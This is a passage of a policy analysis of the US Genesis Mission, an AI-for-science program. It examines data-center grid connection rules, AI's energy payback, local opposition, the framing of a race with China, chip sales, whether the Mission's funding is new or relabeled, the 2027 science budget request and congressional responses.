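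Data-center sites need grid connections, and large customers can wait years for one. On 23 October 2025 Wright directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates transmission between states, to consider a national rule for customers above 20 MW that connect directly to the transmission system. Wright proposed that these customers pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. Those that agreed to cut their use when power is short, or that brought their own generation, would have their connection requests studied faster. The proposal is contentious because states have traditionally controlled how customers connect. Wright asked for a final decision by 30 April 2026, but it is unconfirmed whether the commission adopted the proposal.

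This part of the buildout policy is the most likely to affect the Mission's own computers, because Solstice would be ten times over Wright's threshold. A faster connection would help Argonne, but having to pay for every upgrade could add a large cost to a project whose financing is already unclear.

### Does AI pay back the energy it uses?

In the administration's account, more power plants and power lines allow more computing, and AI in turn helps to produce more energy by helping to design reactors, run the grid and speed up permits. DOE says on its web page that AI "can also be part of the solution" to rising demand, and gives as an example PermitAI, a tool it built to speed up federal environmental reviews.

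Much of the Mission's portfolio applies AI to energy problems. The largest of the 278 projects that the Department of Energy selected in July 2026 is a three-year, $60 million effort to build nuclear facilities faster and more safely and to cut their operating costs, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Other projects deal with fusion and critical minerals. One of the Mission's national challenges is to improve the power grid with digital twins, detailed computer models that engineers update to match the real system.

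The grid work is the best test of the loop because it could produce results soonest. Before a new power plant or data center connects, engineers simulate the grid with it added. They repeat the simulation for many conditions, such as a major line failing on a hot afternoon. If a line would overload, they work out what upgrade would prevent it and who should pay. When one applicant drops out, they may have to redo the studies for the others. An AI model trained on thousands of past simulations can estimate the answers much faster, so engineers need to run the full simulation only on the doubtful cases.

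DOE has announced no measured result from a working grid that would test its target of making decisions 20 to 100 times faster, and none from the nuclear project, which is only months old. A convincing result would have to show that the model is accurate on grids and failures that were not in its training data, since a missed overload can cause a blackout. It would also have to show that grid operators trust the model enough to change their procedures, and that the model speeds up the steps that actually delay projects.

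The last of these may be the hardest. Suppose a power plant waits five years to connect to the grid, and simulations take one of those years. Making the simulations 100 times faster would be useful, but it would shorten the total wait by only about a fifth, because permits, transformers and construction would still take four years.

Data centers are adding to electricity demand now, while a better reactor design or a working fusion plant developed with AI's help would take many years to produce any power. For the rest of this decade, AI will mostly draw power from the grid rather than help supply it.

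### Opposition and electricity bills

On 3 November 2026, voters sided against the industry in nearly every local data-center ballot measure, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026), which lists utility bills, water use and air pollution among the opponents' complaints.

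Data centers can raise other people's electricity bills because utilities usually spread the cost of new lines and plants over all their customers, and because wholesale power prices rise for everyone when demand grows faster than supply. Congress has done little about either problem. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), published in late September, the only step Congress could plausibly take on AI before the elections was a "relatively toothless" measure on consumers' electricity costs.

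The administration wants technology companies to supply their own power. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to build, buy or bring generation for their new data centers. Shale Magazine, an energy industry publication, reports that DOE would provide technical help to connect these plants to the grid without raising household bills. Wright's proposal that large customers pay for their own grid upgrades follows the same principle.

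The pledge addresses the most obvious complaint, but it is not a law. A company that builds its own gas plant still competes with utilities for gas and turbines, which can raise prices even for customers who share no power lines with it. The pledge also does nothing about water or noise.

Little of this affects the Mission directly. Local zoning generally does not bind the federal government on its own land, so a ballot measure could not have stopped Lux and probably could not stop Solstice. Electricity supply is a more direct concern, at least in Illinois. Residents of Joliet, a city about 20 miles from Argonne, have been fighting a proposed 795-acre data center. Shaw Local's *Joliet residents rise up again against proposed data center* (2025) reported that their protests revived just as state regulators warned of a future electricity shortage driven by data centers. ComEd serves both Joliet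 and Argonne. If the shortage comes, a 200 MW research machine will compete for power with the commercial data centers that DOE is helping to build.

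## Does the spending match the claim of a race with China?

The spending only partly matches the claim. The Trump administration describes AI-driven science as a race the United States must win, and in July 2026 it announced more than $5 billion in federal pledges for the Genesis Mission. But DOE paid for most of its early awards from existing budgets. The administration also asked Congress to cut about $5.9 billion a year from NSF and DOE's Office of Science, which funds most federal research in the physical sciences. Congressional appropriators have rejected most of those cuts and the largest increase the administration wanted for AI at DOE.

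### The race argument

In the Genesis order, Trump said the United States was in a "race for global technology dominance" and compared the Mission to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reported that Gil warned in April of "strategic surprise", an advance by a rival so large that the other side cannot recover. Gil named China as the competitor setting the pace.

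The worry makes sense if a small early lead in AI-driven research can grow. A country whose models design better experiments gets better data, which improves its models. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, judges that China is keeping pace with the United States, and in some areas outpacing it, in publications, research facilities, talent and AI-enabled discovery. China also recently took the lead in conventional supercomputing, according to IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, a think tank's analysis of the program. China's spending on AI for science is unconfirmed, so there is no good way to tell whether the Mission is outspending its Chinese counterparts.

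The Manhattan Project is a poor comparison. It cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or more than $30 billion in today's money. It also had one goal, as IFP pointed out, while the Mission has 33 challenges. IFP supports the program but wants DOE to pick fewer priorities, with results Congress can measure.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questions the idea of a sprint. In a research memo that Liu describes, Ding argues that the advantage will go to the country that spreads AI most effectively through research and production, even if another country builds the best frontier systems. Spreading it this way takes skills, infrastructure, close ties between universities and industry, and a long time.

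Gil's fear of surprise is a reason to invest heavily in the few areas where coming second would be disastrous, while Ding's argument is a reason to support training and ordinary university laboratories. The Mission does some of both. Gil wants it to train tens of thousands of scientists and engineers to use AI, and the teams DOE selected in July include 142 universities and 157 companies. A deep cut to NSF is hard to defend on either view, especially Ding's, because NSF pays for much of the university research through which AI would spread.

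### Selling chips to China

The administration's chip policy also fits the race claim poorly. The AI Action Plan recommended stricter enforcement of export controls on AI chips. But on 8 December 2025, two weeks after signing the Genesis order, Trump said he would let NVIDIA sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing such sales case by case instead of refusing them by default. It is unconfirmed whether those terms still applied in December 2026.

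Supporters of the sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take business from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. That could be a sound strategy for a long commercial contest, but it is harder to reconcile with Gil's warning, because a chip that trains chatbots can also train scientific models. The Mission's Lux supercomputer has just over 4,000 GPUs. The H200 is older and slower than the chips in Lux, but several thousand of them would still give a Chinese laboratory a machine of the same general kind.

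### New money and relabeled money

Five announcements account for most of the Mission's publicized funding.

| Date | Announcement | Amount | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | First awards, for a shared science cloud and AI models | Over $320 million | Mostly existing DOE budgets |
| March 2026 | Competition for research teams | $293 million | DOE funds from 2026 and earlier years |
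| July 2026 | Pledges by more than 15 agencies | Over $5 billion | Mostly undisclosed |
| October 2026 | Twelve larger research projects | $159 million | Office of Science; split by year undisclosed |
| November 2026 | Running total from industry | $2.5 billion | Largely computing time, access to models and other help in kind |

These amounts overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. For example, the July pledge probably includes the awards from the March competition.

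FedScoop reported that Gil announced the first $320 million to a House committee. The money was to start preparing the national laboratories' decades of data and to build AI models from it. According to IFP, most of the December and March funding came from DOE's regular appropriations, including efforts that the Office of Science already supported, and from the laboratories' discretionary research funds. The challenges also draw largely on existing projects. The nuclear energy challenge, for instance, builds on digital twins from Idaho National Laboratory.

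The clearest new money comes from the One Big Beautiful Bill, the tax and spending law that Trump signed in July 2025. According to IFP, it gave DOE $150 million for civilian AI-for-science work and another $115 million for the National Nuclear Security Administration, DOE's nuclear weapons agency. Congress passed the law more than four months before the Mission existed. Even if DOE spent all $265 million on the first two funding rounds, that would cover about 43 percent of their roughly $614 million total.

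Relabeling existing projects was partly the plan. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the order had DOE and the White House spend a year showing what they could do with existing authority and appropriations. Those projects may well benefit from sharing data and computers, but relabeling their budgets does not provide the larger national effort that a race suggests.

The $5 billion pledge is harder to classify because the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) calls it "Federal commitments" and gives no breakdown by agency or year. Besides making awards, the agencies are to contribute datasets and research facilities, many of which already exist. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, is contributing its health records and genetic data.

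AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) collected figures that officials gave at the Mission's summit that week. DOE was providing over $250 million for research awards. NASA's administrator estimated over $100 million across the next few years. The Defense Department said it was "on track" to commit over $200 million from fiscal year 2026 and over $1.3 billion from 2027. These total about $1.85 billion, leaving more than $3 billion without a public explanation. Four-fifths of the $1.85 billion is military, and most of that depends on a 2027 budget that Congress had not passed.

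The industry support is new to federal science, but most of it is not cash. By July the Mission's consortium had promised over $800 million, according to AIP, including $40 million from Google in cloud credits and AI tokens (units of text that companies use to price their models). By November the industry total had reached $2.5 billion, Wilkinson reported. If companies value their credits at retail prices, the credits cost them less to provide than the stated amount. Research teams can use the credits for computing, but not to pay graduate students or repair instruments.

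### How many projects there are

In July the Department of Energy (DOE) selected 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations four. In October it added 12 large projects and six small ones, for a total of 296. But *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a first-year total of 297. The extra project is unexplained, and may be an award that DOE added between the two announcements. The number of projects under way could be lower than either total, because DOE reserved the right to cancel a selection while negotiating its terms.

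Most of the projects are small. Under the rules the Department of Energy (DOE) published in March, a Phase I award pays $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and a Phase II award pays $6 million to $15 million over three years. DOE told applicants in its *Genesis Mission RFA FAQs* (2026) to expect mostly Phase I awards in the first year. DOE's July total of over $250 million fits that. If every project except the $60 million nuclear one were in Phase I, the whole group would cost between $199 million and $268 million.

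The small awards matter for the race claim because they end soon. A nine-month project that began in late summer 2026 will run out of money around mid-2027. Its team can then compete for a Phase II award, if there is money for one.

The funding for the larger awards is also unclear. The Department of Energy (DOE) said it had $293.76 million available for the competition and that funding for later years would depend on Congress. The July and October awards total more than $409 million. Either DOE found more money after March, or the total includes money for later years of the three-year projects, which Congress has yet to fund.

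### The 2027 budget request

In April 2026 the administration asked Congress for less money for science in fiscal year 2027. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Request* proposes $7.14 billion for the Office of Science, $1.1 billion (13 percent) less than in 2026. It also presents AI, and the Mission in particular, as a main priority for the office.

Most divisions would lose research money. Zhang reported a proposed 54 percent cut to biological and environmental research, 20 percent to basic energy sciences (largely chemistry and materials), and 9 percent each to nuclear physics and high energy physics. The computing division would lose 1 percent overall, with money shifted from mathematics and computing research to AI, quantum science and supercomputers. The cut to basic energy sciences is the strangest, because the program is meant to use AI to discover new materials, and the models learn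 from materials that researchers have to make and measure.

NSF would lose much more than the Office of Science. Liu puts NSF's 2026 budget at about $8.8 billion and the request at $4.0 billion, a 55 percent cut. The proposed cuts of $4.8 billion to NSF and $1.1 billion to the Office of Science total about $5.9 billion for a single year.

The $5.9 billion in cuts can't be subtracted from the $5 billion pledge to get the government's net spending on the race, because the pledge covers several years and the cuts are annual. The pledge also includes money that would remain inside the reduced budgets, such as DOE's own awards, and money from agencies like the Defense Department that are not part of the $5.9 billion. The cuts are also only a request.

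A fairer test is whether total federal research funding is rising. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Kratsios said on the day of the $5 billion announcement that this funding was set to decline in 2027.

The administration could argue that AI will let scientists do more with less money, but the cuts would come at once and DOE has not yet shown any such gains. At 7.2 percent a year, the rate the doubling goal requires, gains would take two years to make up for the Office of Science cut and more than 11 years to make up for the NSF cut.

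Asad Ramzanali, who was chief of staff at the White House science office under Biden, welcomed the March competition but worried about the proposed cut to NSF. He told Liu that the Mission should be one part of a larger federal research portfolio and cannot replace NSF, which for decades supported the work behind today's AI. Future advances may come from biologists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists as well as AI researchers.

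An NSF representative replied that the two agencies' work is complementary, and that American leadership in AI needs both the Mission and the National AI Research Resource, NSF's program for giving researchers computing and data. The agencies' leaders are also coordinating on education and training. The reply explains how the programs fit together, but it does not answer Ramzanali. If DOE's platform and NSF's researchers each make the other more useful, cutting NSF in half also reduces what the country gets from the platform.

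There is less evidence that cuts have already slowed AI research. Liu cites a researcher at the University of North Carolina whose computer science department limited recruitment to three graduate research scholars for lack of funding. That limit began in 2024, before Trump returned to office, so his cuts cannot have caused it.

### What Congress has done

Congress has favored more funding for general science than the administration has, and less for the administration's AI plans. The House Appropriations Committee proposed a 1 percent increase for the Office of Science, according to AIP's *The Week of May 25, 2026* (2026). House appropriators backed a 20 percent cut to NSF, but the Senate committee's draft would give NSF a modest increase, as McKenzie (2026) reported in November in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*.

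Both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion request for DOE's AI and quantum office and its supercomputers. The Senate draft instead allows up to about $467.8 million for Mission-related work across three DOE offices, according to Wilkinson. That ceiling is higher than the amount DOE offered in its March competition, and specifying an amount in the spending plan would give the Mission firmer support than relying on DOE to fund it from its general research budget.

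The administration's rejected request would have taken $1.1 billion from the Office of Science and moved $1.2 billion of unspent hydrogen money into the AI and quantum office. DOE would have had about as much for science and computing as before, but more would have gone to machines and less to research grants. A supercomputer can speed up much research, but researchers must have problems to run on it.

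Gil has asked Congress for more research money and a bipartisan law that writes the Mission into statute. He told Axios in *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that the Mission needs both to outlast changes in politics. The March competition drew about two and a half times as many applications as DOE's next largest, which is evidence of demand. Even with such a law, Congress would have to fund the Mission each year.

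As of 23 November 2026, Congress had not agreed on a final budget for 2027. DOE and its laboratories were running at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. Another stopgap would keep the laboratories open but probably delay the Mission's expansion, because such laws usually bar agencies from starting new programs.

### Did physics pay for the Mission?

Physicists fear that DOE's turn to AI will come at the expense of its other research. In a November 2025 reorganization, DOE created new offices for AI and fusion. Cho, a reporter for *Science*, found scientists worried that DOE would carve these out of the Office of Science and leave it as an "office of misfit research". In March 2026 DOE said it would merge the office's nuclear physics and high energy physics programs. DOE cited "synergy" between the two, but many researchers feared that both fields would lose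 importance as the office turned to AI, according to Cho's *Energy Department merges nuclear and particle physics programs, unsettling researchers* (2026).

The most specific figures come from a weaker source, the blog of a company that sells grant-writing software. Almeida (2026), in *The DOE Is Going All-In on AI*, put nuclear physics research grants at about $196 million after an 18 percent cut, out of an $866 million program budget. Almeida added that DOE was expected to take another 10 percent from each Office of Science program for the Mission. Nuclear physicists calculated that this would leave no money to renew the roughly one-third of ordinary grants due to expire that year.

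Applied to the whole Office of Science budget, the 10 percent figure would raise about $824 million, far more than the $614 million DOE had announced for the Mission by then. The figure may have applied only to research spending, or it may have been a planning figure that DOE never fully put into effect.

Even a modest levy could shrink research grants sharply, because accelerators and construction projects are hard to cut quickly. The Department of Energy (2026) put the high energy physics budget at $1.235 billion, of which only $430.6 million was for research. If that program gave up 10 percent of its budget without cutting facilities or projects, research would lose about 29 percent of its funding.

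In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil pushed back on reports that his office was diverting research funds to the Mission. He could be right in a narrow sense. Congress usually gives the Office of Science money for broad programs, and DOE has some freedom to choose the projects within them. If a program funds an AI project in place of an older line of experiments, the money is still being spent within the program Congress funded.

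IFP's account of the funding supports the physicists' broader concern, since money from a fairly flat research budget has to be taken from other work. It does not show that nuclear physics lost any particular amount. DOE would have to publish how much each program contributed to the Mission and which grants it would otherwise have funded to settle that.
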